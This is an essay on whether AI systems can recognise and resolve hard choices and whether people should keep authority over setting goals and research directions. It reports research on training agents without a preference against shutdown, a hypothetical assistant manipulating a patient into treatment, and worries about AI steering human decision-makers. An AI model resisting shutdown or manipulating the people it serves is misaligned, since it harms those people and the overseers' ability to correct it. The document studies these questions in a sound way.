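The Pareto front contains both bundles for all three shoppers, because it depends only on more of each fruit being better. It therefore can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or an ordinary preference. The agent also has to choose one point on the front eventually, and if it uses a set of weights to do so, it again has a complete ranking.

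Wang calls this inability to recognise hard choices the *Identification Problem*. Signs of hesitation, such as giving each option a probability of about one half, wouldn't identify a hard choice, since the agent might instead lack information or find the options equally good.

The problem matters most where people want a system to respect several values. Suppose all experts agreed that an organ allocation system should consider both efficiency and fairness, but that no exact ratio between the two was correct. A system that weighted them 50:50 would use a ratio that no expert thought correct. A system may also draw the wrong conclusion from people's choices. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may already prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought, but a system trained on the booking data would learn in each case that Lisbon was better.

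Wang adds that people would distrust an agent that never found any choice hard, just as they would worry about a student who abandoned his mother without hesitating. This argument is weaker because, as Wang acknowledges, people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to struggle.

### An ensemble of weights

Wang suggests a way for machines to identify hard choices. It builds on a theory by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, on which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang's agent would likewise contain several scoring models with slightly different weights, and would have a preference only when all of them agreed. Here is how two such models would compare Lisbon with Barcelona:

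| Lisbon's cost score | Cost 0.4, architecture 0.6 | Cost 0.6, architecture 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Barcelona, 6.8 to 6.2 | Lisbon, 6.8 to 6.2 | Hard |
| 8.2 | Barcelona, 6.8 to 6.28 | Lisbon, 6.92 to 6.2 | Hard |
| 9.6 | Lisbon, 6.84 to 6.8 | Lisbon, 7.76 to 6.2 | Lisbon |

The small price cut no longer determines the choice, but a large one does. The models rank the options differently whenever Lisbon's cost score is between 7 and 9.5, whereas the equal-weight agent has a tie only at exactly 8. Both models rank the cheaper Lisbon trip above the more expensive one, so the ensemble avoids the mistake that the 0.3 margin produced.

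Economists have studied preferences of this kind for decades. If $W$ is the set of permissible weights, then

$$A \succ B \iff w \cdot A > w \cdot B \ \text{ for every } w \in W$$

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes this "multi-utility" tradition as giving up completeness but keeping transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. In the paper's data on choices under uncertainty, people violate both, so an ensemble would capture only part of how people choose.

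Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and hasn't tested whether it is feasible. Somebody would still have to choose the range of weights, and a wider range would make more choices hard. But each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, so if the proposal works, the Identification Problem applies to agents with a single complete ranking and not to optimisers in general.

An experiment with much simpler agents supports this narrower conclusion. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, wanted agents that have no preference about how long they run, and so no reason to resist being switched off. They trained agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button made an episode last longer. In one grid, the best available coin was worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. An agent that collects a coin of value $c$ receives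 the reward

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $i$ is the episode's place in a series, and $N$ is how many earlier episodes had the same length. There are $k$ possible lengths, and $m$ is the most an agent could collect in an episode of the length it chose. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that collects the best coin in its second episode gets a reward of about 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches to the other. The agent can't tell which episode it is in, so it can't alternate deliberately. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can, which is roughly what the trained agents learned to do.

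Raising the long episode's best coin from 3 to 4 wouldn't change this policy, because $c$ and $m$ would rise together. The agent would still choose the length at random, although it would take the 4 over a 3 if both were available in a long episode. Its behaviour would therefore pass the small improvement test even though its reward is a single number.

Thornley and colleagues use "lacking a preference" to mean only that an agent chooses at random. Wang could reply that these agents don't recognise any choice as hard, since their designers decided in advance which options to leave unranked. That is fair, but the experiment still shows that training with a single-number reward doesn't have to produce a complete ranking.

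An agent with an ensemble might not stay undecided for long, however. *Why not subagents* discusses the argument that the parts of such an agent would make contracts with each other until its preferences were complete. Suppose an agent is planning two trips and changes a default booking only if both its models score the change as an improvement. Changing the first booking is worth +2 on one model and −0.5 on the other, and changing the second is worth −0.5 and +2. The agent would reject either change alone, but together they are worth +1.5 on each model, so it makes both if it considers them as a package. If it keeps making such deals, it ends up trading cost against architecture at a fixed rate.

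### Is the hardness only uncertainty?

The small improvement test can't prove by itself that options are incommensurable, because ignorance can produce the same result. If nobody knows which of two sealed jars holds more coins, adding one coin to the left jar doesn't help anyone decide. Yet either one jar holds more or they hold the same number. The test gave the same result for Sartre's student, who may simply not have known which course was better.

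The philosopher Ruth Chang gives an example of a hard choice that is meant to exclude ignorance as the cause, and Goodman defends it. A diner has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, cares only about which tastes better to her, and finds that neither does. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet. Since she is the authority on her own taste, she doesn't seem to be missing any fact. A sceptic can answer that people are often unsure how much they like something, particularly when comparing very different flavours.

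Another possibility is that "better" is vague, like "bald". There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald until somebody makes the word more precise, and likewise no fact yet about which holiday is better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that all comparative expressions obey a principle they call Comparability. This principle implies that if two holidays can be compared for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. If they are right, there are no incommensurable options in Wang's sense, and the student's difficulty needs another explanation.

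This dispute affects what the holiday agent should do after the price cut. Suppose there is a correct set of weights, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be 0.4/0.6 or 0.6/0.4. Lisbon's average score is then

$$0.5 \times 6.28 + 0.5 \times 6.92 = 6.6$$

and Barcelona's is 6.5. Lisbon is the better bet, so the simple optimiser was right to book it, and someone who stays undecided is passing up a small expected gain. If no set of weights is correct, the agent has nothing to bet on, and averaging only introduces a third set of weights with no better claim than the other two. Wang relies on this distinction to separate the ensemble from *robust optimisation*, a method for acting well when the correct weights exist but are unknown.

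Wang also says that behaviour can't reveal which of these situations an agent is in, because people grasp incommensurability by reflecting on their values. If behaviour isn't enough, the evidence that people recognise incommensurable options, and aren't just uncertain, comes mainly from their reports about their own deliberation. Language models can produce such reports too, which complicates the comparison between people and machines.

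### Language models that play the part of a decision-maker

Wang doesn't claim that the argument about weighted sums applies directly to language models. A model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona predicts a likely continuation of the text. It doesn't want good seafood or a cheap flight, so in Wang's view it is playing the part of a decision-maker. Wang accepts that an advanced model would probably call Sartre's case hard and analyse it well, but regards this as predicting what people say about hard choices rather than facing one.

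That view is reasonable for a model that only gives advice. It is less satisfying when the model runs as an agent and books the flight, because the user ends up in one city or the other whether or not a decision theorist would say the model made a choice. Wang grants that studies of language models' behaviour deserve attention for this reason, but says that none of them has shown a model identifying options as incommensurable. Research published since then mostly supports this claim.

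Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different risks and returns by answering with a single label, such as A or B. The study scores completeness as the probability that the answer is one of the labels on offer. A model that answers "A" therefore gets a full score even if it has no settled preference, while one that begins to explain that neither option is better is marked down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models are more decisive across many comparisons and interprets this as completeness emerging with scale, though it cautions that the preferences might still be arbitrary. Greater decisiveness may also mean that larger models are worse at treating hard choices as hard.

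A study of repeated choices comes closer to Wang's ensemble. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Some of the answers formed cycles. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

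To find out whether this was just noise, they used a condition that holds whenever choices come from one ranking plus independent random errors. Let $p_{ij}$ be how often a model chooses $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

The small improvement test is a special case. Suppose a model always chooses the cheaper Lisbon trip over the more expensive one, and chooses the more expensive one over Barcelona half the time. The condition then requires it to choose the cheaper trip over Barcelona every time. An agent that finds the choice hard would still split its answers, which would violate the condition.

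All the models violated it on all the tasks, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues often predicted the choices better by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings. They estimated how many rankings each model effectively used:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
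| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 |

These rankings resemble Hájek and Rabinowicz's jurors, but they can't all reflect incommensurable values, because two of these models used several rankings even for the question of which city has more inhabitants, which has a correct answer. As with the coin jars, ignorance can produce the same pattern as a hard choice. Circular preferences may not be a sign of hard choices either. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) argues that an agent faces a hard choice when incomplete preferences prevent it from optimising, but not when circular preferences do.

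The rankings also have a different role from those in Wang's ensemble, where disagreement among them marks a choice as hard. In the model that fits the data, a single ranking produces each answer, so a user sees a confident choice and no sign that another attempt might have produced a different one. Developers could ask an AI model the same question many times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning, but they would have to distinguish hard choices from missing knowledge. They could supply the relevant facts and check whether the disagreement remains.

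### From recognising a hard choice to settling it

Wang argues that even if engineers solve the Identification Problem, and the holiday agent correctly reports that the choice is hard, the agent still faces a *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a hard choice means deliberating until one forms a preference that one lacked before. Flipping a coin selects a city but leaves the agent without a preference.

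In *An internalist approach to hard choices*, Wang (2024) argues that people's reasons depend on their desires. Someone facing a hard choice desires neither option more than the other, so they can gain more reason for one only by coming to desire it more. On this view, Sartre's student resolves his choice by changing what he wants, and becomes a somewhat different person. An artificial agent would have to change its own objectives, and Wang says no known technology lets it do this as people do.

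Wang relies on expert opinion for this claim rather than trying to prove it, since it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Some systems already modify their reward models to a limited extent. Wang doesn't count them as counterexamples because the changes follow higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes, whereas people don't usually revise their desires to serve a higher authority.

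But whether an agent can revise its objectives doesn't depend on whose purposes the revision serves. If a company built an agent to sell holidays, and the agent reconsidered its aims just as the student did, it would still have this ability. Parents and schools also shape how children weigh one thing against another, partly for their own purposes, and people don't conclude from this that the children can't deliberate.

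The holiday agent could give itself a preference by deleting one of its two scoring models. Wang rightly says that this is trivial and doesn't resolve the hard choice, because no deliberation supports deleting one model rather than the other. If the agent discovered that its user had hardly looked at a building on the last three trips, it would have a good reason to delete the model that favours architecture. But that would suggest that the choice was never hard, and that the agent was missing a fact about its user. So the agent seems able either to learn something or to choose arbitrarily, and it isn't obvious that people can do anything else.

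### Chang and Goodman on commitment

Chang's theory describes a different human ability. She says that hard choices arise when options are *on a par*, which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that the usual three relations may suit lengths and weights but don't suit values. Her terms differ from Wang's. As Goodman explains, Chang calls things incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement, and she points out that this doesn't make a choice hard. Falling in love and watching television have no common unit, but most people wouldn't struggle to choose between them.

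When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason by committing to one option. If the student commits to caring for his mother, he gains a reason to stay that he didn't have before. He could also stay without committing, which Chang calls drifting. Committing to an option doesn't mean discovering a fact, but Chang denies that it is arbitrary.

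In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should learn to recognise hard choices so that people can provide the commitment. She holds that, as far as the options themselves are concerned, a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain or when the options can't be compared, but never when they are on a par. Her research group is building "toy" versions of such a system, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. In recruitment, for example, the program would apply a firm's criteria until it reached two candidates on a par. The hiring committee would then decide what mattered most, and its decision would shape how the program worked in future.

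This could work well for hiring, where a committee can take an afternoon to decide. Wang objects that a self-driving car can't wait for its passenger to reflect on the value of a smoother ride. Wang also sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, but agrees with Chang that people shouldn't settle every hard choice this way.

Goodman goes further than Chang and argues that AI can't resolve hard choices at all. Machine learning needs an objective function that turns every outcome into a single number, and single numbers can't represent options on a par. He uses the same point against Russell's proposal that machines learn what people value by watching them choose. If the student's commitment creates part of what he values, a machine watching him before he commits has no complete set of values to learn.

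The objection to Russell is good, provided commitment works as Chang describes. The general argument is less convincing because it requires the number used in training to determine how the trained system ranks its options. But the coin-collecting agents learned from a single number and still left some options unranked.

Goodman's main example is a program that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions can't generally all hold at once. To see why, suppose a program scores every candidate either 0.8 or 0.2, and that among both men and women, 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers would do the job well. A given score then means the same thing for both groups.

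| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scoring 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Candidates scoring 0.2 | 50 | 80 |
| Candidates who would do the job well | 50 | 32 |
| Average score of those candidates | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A good candidate from the second group can expect a lower score than an equally good one from the first. Correcting this would make the same score mean different things in the two groups. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

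The proof shows that the definitions conflict, but not that they are on a par. Ben's two bundles of fruit also involved a trade-off, and he preferred one of them. In a particular setting, one kind of unfairness might be clearly worse than the other. Goodman needs a further argument that careful people who knew all the facts would still find neither definition better. He also says that delegating such choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable", and the second charge does not depend on the first.

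### Is human resolution more than picking?

Chang's account has its own difficulty. Before the student commits, his options are on a par, so he has no more reason to commit to his mother than to the Free French. His commitment could then be an arbitrary pick that he afterwards stands by. The holiday agent could similarly pick one of its sets of weights at random, use it for every later trip, and cite it when asked why it kept choosing Lisbon.

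Psychologists have found that people's preferences move towards what they choose. In *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025), participants rated features of jobs before and after choosing between two companies. On average, their preferences moved 25.6 points towards the job they chose, though the changes ranged from 102.4 points away from it to 140.8 points towards it. The average shift fits Wang's claim that people resolve choices by changing what they want, but it fits equally well with people picking a job and then persuading themselves that they like it, because measurements taken only before and after can't show whether the choice or the change in preferences came first.

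Goodman supports the idea that choosing helps to create preferences by citing a study in which even infants came to prefer what they had chosen. The study does support this, but it also suggests that such changes don't require a developed sense of self or deliberation about what kind of person to be. Something similar may happen in language models. In classic experiments on cognitive dissonance, people who write an essay against their own opinion tend to move towards what they wrote, especially if they felt free to refuse. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency that depend on free choice.

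This does not prove that the student merely picked. *Hard choices and ultimate ends* (2024) argues that some ways of choosing arbitrarily are legitimate in a hard choice and others are not, so a resolution could include an arbitrary step without being like a coin toss. The student might imagine each life in detail, notice that he thinks of the war mostly as revenge, and find that he wants revenge less. His preference would then have changed before he chose, for a reason he could explain. He would probably also weigh revenge differently in later decisions unrelated to his mother or the war.

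An experimenter could look for the same signs in an AI agent. The agent would record its preferences several times while deliberating, then face unrelated choices involving the same values. An agent that picked at random and kept the winning weights would also be consistent afterwards, but its preferences would change at the moment of the random draw, and nothing it had considered beforehand would explain the direction of the change. If an agent's preferences instead changed gradually, in response to considerations that also changed its later choices, it would be hard to maintain that only people can resolve hard choices. Wang could still object that the agent was following a learning process that people had designed for their own ends.

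## The view that setting goals is a matter of authority

Even if an AI system could think through a hard choice as well as Sartre's student did, or better, it wouldn't be entitled to decide for him whether to leave his mother, because the decision is his. Some people reason the same way about what a company should build or what scientists should study. They needn't claim that AI systems choose goals badly, and they wouldn't hand over the choice just because the systems improved.

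### Capacity and standing

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that rational beings differ from everything else in nature because they set ends for themselves. They can do so on two kinds of principle. A being is *heteronomous* if it settles its ends by principles of the form "if I am to reach X, I must do Y". It is *autonomous* if it settles them by the categorical imperative, which applies whatever a person wants and requires them to act only on principles that everyone could follow. Franz argues in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous* that AI machines use only the first kind, and doubts that they freely choose even to do that. Franz suggests that they are heteronomous only in a derivative sense, as tools of beings that do set ends.

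The claim that AI systems cannot set goals is about what machines can do, and a future machine might prove it wrong. Having the authority to decide, so that others must respect the decision, is a different matter. Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023) illustrates the difference with a patient who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, although she knows it would be good for her overall. An AI assistant that tries to satisfy people's preferences over their whole lives might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into it. Wright thinks the assistant should first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. The patient has the authority to decide even though the assistant is right that the treatment would be good for her.

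People can have standing to set goals even if they judge badly, and good judgment doesn't give a stranger standing to run someone else's household. Being able to set ends may give a being some claim to run its own life, but not a right to run other people's. The same would hold for an AI system with ends of its own.

Wright's case is easy in one way, because the treatment mainly affects the person who refuses it. Research priorities affect millions of people who disagree with each other, so respect for one person's will can't determine what those priorities should be.

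### Two tests for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni make an argument about authority that applies to a whole community. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly, for example by supplying a vaccine against a new virus, but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers, but that someone would still have to decide what to ask and what to do with the results. If the oracle disappeared, nobody could carry on its work.

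They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding, pursued in service of human ends. They define understanding as the ability to explain a claim, to challenge it and if necessary reject it, and to continue the work without depending on a particular AI system. No single scientist needs to understand everything, but the understanding has to exist somewhere among people, and each generation has to pass it on.

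- **Human understanding:** A task may go to AI only if scientists, as a community, could still explain the results, defend them and argue against them without its help, and won't lose the skills this takes.
- **Human direction:** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Institutions and affected communities have authority over priorities and uses, and researchers over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

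Heidari and Mohseni deliberately assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They give three reasons why the tests would still apply. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people notice and correct failures, since a system that has been accurate so far may go wrong in a new field or pursue aims that people don't share. And a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, which requires that they be able to contest what they are told.

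Someone who cares only about cures could reject the first reason. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the second would be weaker if researchers could verify that an AI system was reliable and shared human aims. The third reason, self-determination, is the basis of the direction test and doesn't depend on AI making mistakes.

A further objection to this view is that an AI system that knew everyone's values perfectly could choose the research questions people would have chosen. Heidari and Mohseni reply partly that values aren't fixed facts, because people form them by deliberating. This resembles Chang's idea that commitment creates reasons, and it would mean that there is no settled answer for the AI to know before people deliberate. Their comparison with a perfectly forecast election is a stronger reply, because the winner's authority comes from the voting even when the forecast is right.

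People who hold this view accept that an AI system could gain the authority to set goals, but only if a community granted it, however skilled the system was. Communities decide whom to admit as members and whom to hold responsible, and they have changed both before. At present, scientists can't sanction an AI system as they would a colleague, and it has no reputation to lose. If future systems could answer for their claims, people would have to decide whether to let them help set goals.

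### One project, phase by phase

Suppose a hospital team wants to know why some patients still have pain a year after a knee replacement. The two tests would divide the work roughly like this:

| Phase | What AI can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | List and rank possible causes | Pick one within the priorities that patients and funders set, with a named researcher answering for it |
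| Choosing a method | Propose designs and criticise the team's | Understand the design well enough to judge whether it fits |
| Collecting and analysing data | Screen earlier studies and extract figures | Interview patients about living with pain |
| Checking | Rerun the analysis and fix routine bugs | Understand any correction that changes the result |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | Decide what the results mean, ideally before seeing the AI's reading |
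| Writing | Expand and polish the draft | Work out the argument first and be able to defend every claim |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | Evaluate the central argument and answer to the editor for the verdict |

How much of the data work the team can delegate to AI depends on which part of it produces understanding. In a review of earlier studies, understanding comes mostly from combining the results, so AI can do the searching. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in ethnography the relationship between researcher and participant is the method, and long interviews about pain are similar. Replication mainly confirms a result, so other groups could leave it to AI.

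A doctoral student on the team would do more of the work without AI until senior colleagues judged her competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood the library less well, were worse at debugging, and hadn't saved a significant amount of time.

Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a cause or just accepted the one at the top of the AI's list. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely mostly on what others can check. The researcher has to give reasons for the choice and answer for the work without AI's help in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers.

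Suppose the AI does the entire analysis and finds that a cheap drug prevents much of the pain, and a clinical trial confirms it. Surgeons could start using the drug, but the scientific record would list the finding as *verified* but not yet *understood*. Heidari and Mohseni treat the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 the same way. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but a mathematician can follow such a proof line by line and learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

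### Control requires choosing the goal

Chin and colleagues also think that people need to set goals, but they start from a definition of control instead of an account of science. They write

$$f(g,s) \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

where $g$ is a goal and $s$ is the system for reaching it. The answer is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Suppose $g$ is keeping an office at 20°C. People are in control *of that goal* if they have heating that can do it. To be in control without qualification, they must also be able to choose $g$.

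Chin and colleagues stress that a working system, however powerful, only accounts for *reaching* goals. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 20°C, the tenants may be comfortable, but they can't decide to save money by letting the temperature drop to 17°C, and a better boiler won't change that. An AI system could likewise reliably give people what they asked for last year and leave them with no way to ask for something else.

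They describe three ways in which people or organisations can lose the ability to set goals. People may be unable to set any, for instance because a group can no longer come together to decide. They may set goals that are unattainable or defeat each other, and AI can encourage this by leading a company to overestimate what its software can do. Or they may be unable to change goals sensibly, as when a recommender system radicalises people and they replace productive goals with unproductive ones. In all three cases, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

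Control at one level also doesn't require control at every level. In one of their examples, a delivery company decides which parcels must arrive and sets the routes, while each driver decides how to drive the truck. People could similarly choose the major aims and leave thousands of smaller ones to AI.

But the definition only covers who is in control, not who ought to be. For Chin and colleagues, any actor that can set goals could hold control, including an AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. If such systems set and reached all the important goals, the world would be under control, but not human control. Objecting to that requires a further claim about authority, such as Heidari and Mohseni's claim about self-determination.

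### In a company's rules and a pope's address

In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the company's own models. The 37-page draft is meant to keep superintelligence under meaningful human control and to guide Microsoft's models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail at a task if it can complete the task only by working around the rules.

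These rules fit the view that people have the right to decide. But a company might write the same rules only because it expected its models to make mistakes, and it might relax them once the models had a good record. Someone who thinks the issue is authority wouldn't relax them for that reason.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an October 30 address to a meeting about AI, is closer to the second attitude. He says the decisive question is what AI should serve, not simply what it can do. He also says that some decisions must never be delegated, and that those about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and accountable human control. One of his reasons is that a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database may come to count as mere data. He also warns that giving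 AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. A more accurate list of suspects wouldn't address either worry.

### When people only approve what AI suggests

A critic can say that human authority is hollow if AI does all the work of choosing and a person just signs the result. Suppose an AI system narrows 1,000 possible research questions down to five, and a committee picks one of them. Picking one option out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no decisions, if each one halves the options that remain. These divide as follows:

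$$\underbrace{\log_2 200}_{\text{AI: } 7.6} + \underbrace{\log_2 5}_{\text{committee: } 2.3} = \log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

So the AI has done more than three-quarters of the selecting before the committee meets.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that people must set the standards for judging the AI's proposals, adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and have real power to reject it. This answer works well for the shortlist. If the committee said beforehand which patients and outcomes mattered most, the AI was applying the committee's standard. If the AI also chose the standard, the committee's authority is mostly nominal. Job titles won't show which is the case, since calling a person the "approver" can leave it unclear who has the right to decide. Similarly, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that in research systems made up of several AI agents, labels such as "planner"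 or "critic" describe what each agent is expected to do but may leave open who has that right.

Requiring people to state reasons is a weaker check than it looks, because the AI can supply the reasons too. It can also influence what people want. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike, and that AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science. They allow that more capable systems might correct this by deliberately varying their assumptions. But a system that decides how much variety researchers see also strongly influences what they choose.

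How often a committee agrees with an AI is a poor measure of the committee's independence. If it accepts 98 proposals out of 100, it may be rubber-stamping them, or the proposals may be excellent. One could learn more by occasionally including a proposal that conflicts with the committee's stated priorities. If the committee approved most of these as well, its authority would be only formal.

That result would weaken the argument from self-determination, which rests on the value of people actually deliberating, because a committee that signs whatever it receives isn't deliberating. It wouldn't show that the AI should have the authority instead, just as low turnout doesn't entitle pollsters to appoint a government.

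### When AI would choose better

The other objection is that patients may die if people insist on leading research themselves when AI-led research could cure a disease years sooner.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. They add that relying on things nobody understands has a cost of its own, because people can't anticipate or correct the consequences. In an emergency, they would let AI carry out and interpret the research without waiting for people to understand it, on four conditions:

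- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, agree through a democratic process.
- The researchers disclose what they have done.
- The results get priority for later study.

People would still have to decide what the research was for. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, since money spent explaining treatments that already work can't go towards finding new ones.

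These replies mostly defend the understanding test. How much is lost through human *direction* depends on what "better" means. Suppose an AI system recommends a research programme that would save 10,000 years of life, while the public prefers one that would save 8,000 but includes work on rare childhood diseases. The public's choice saves 2,000 fewer years of life. But if the public also cares about children whom medicine has neglected, its choice may be better by its own standard. If people decide on reflection that only the total matters, they can adopt the AI's programme, because the direction test doesn't require anyone to ignore a better proposal.

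The test therefore does harm mainly when people decide slowly, make mistakes or give in to narrow interests, and so reject a programme that would serve their own aims better. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this happens, and want people to override AI proposals openly so that others can contest the decision.

Even so, a bad decision often harms people who didn't make it. Wright's patient mainly harms herself if she chooses badly, but a committee that picks the wrong disease harms patients who had no say. Heidari and Mohseni grant that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from those affected, and conclude that more people should take part in choosing them.

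The comparison with elections is therefore strongest for major public priorities, which citizens could debate and vote on. It is a much weaker argument for preserving the authority of a drug company's board, which no patient elected. If an AI system that faithfully combined patients' preferences replaced the board, patients might well have more say than they do now. Heidari and Mohseni welcome the use of such systems to propose research agendas, but would still leave the decision to accountable people.

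## How AI performs on given research problems and on choosing research directions

Having people choose the research questions has a greater downside if AI systems would choose better. So far, researchers have found it much easier to measure how well these systems solve problems people give them than how well they choose problems themselves, because a given problem often comes with a way to score the answer.

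### Problems that people supplied

*TasteVal*, a benchmark from October 2026, has eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts, each with a score to raise. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

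In simplified form, the benchmark compares them by

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $C(s)$ is the computing time each needed to reach a score $s$, and $s$ is the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20. Then $M = 40/20 = 2$, meaning that the model needed half as much computing time for the same result. If the model instead spent 40 hours reaching a score that the expert had passed after 10, $M$ would be 0.25.

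Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average $M$ of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differ a lot between tasks. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025 the leading models' $M$ has doubled about every three months, but their final scores, regardless of the time taken, have improved much more slowly.

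The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied by chance and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts nor the models did anything very original. An AI judge compared 540 of the models' submissions and all of the experts' with the existing literature and found no newly invented component in any of them.

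Anthropic runs a simpler test whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster a person could make it with more time.

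The company also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score was the share of a gap that a method recovers,

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

where the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the people would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the people, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

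The largest example is in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The model didn't have to work out which questions were worth asking.

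### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which AI safety projects experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher scored higher.

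Fable 5 did best, at 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Most other leading models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the labels 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error of Fable 5's score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.05$$

so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is uncertain too. Four of the proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them, 52 pairs remain, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%.

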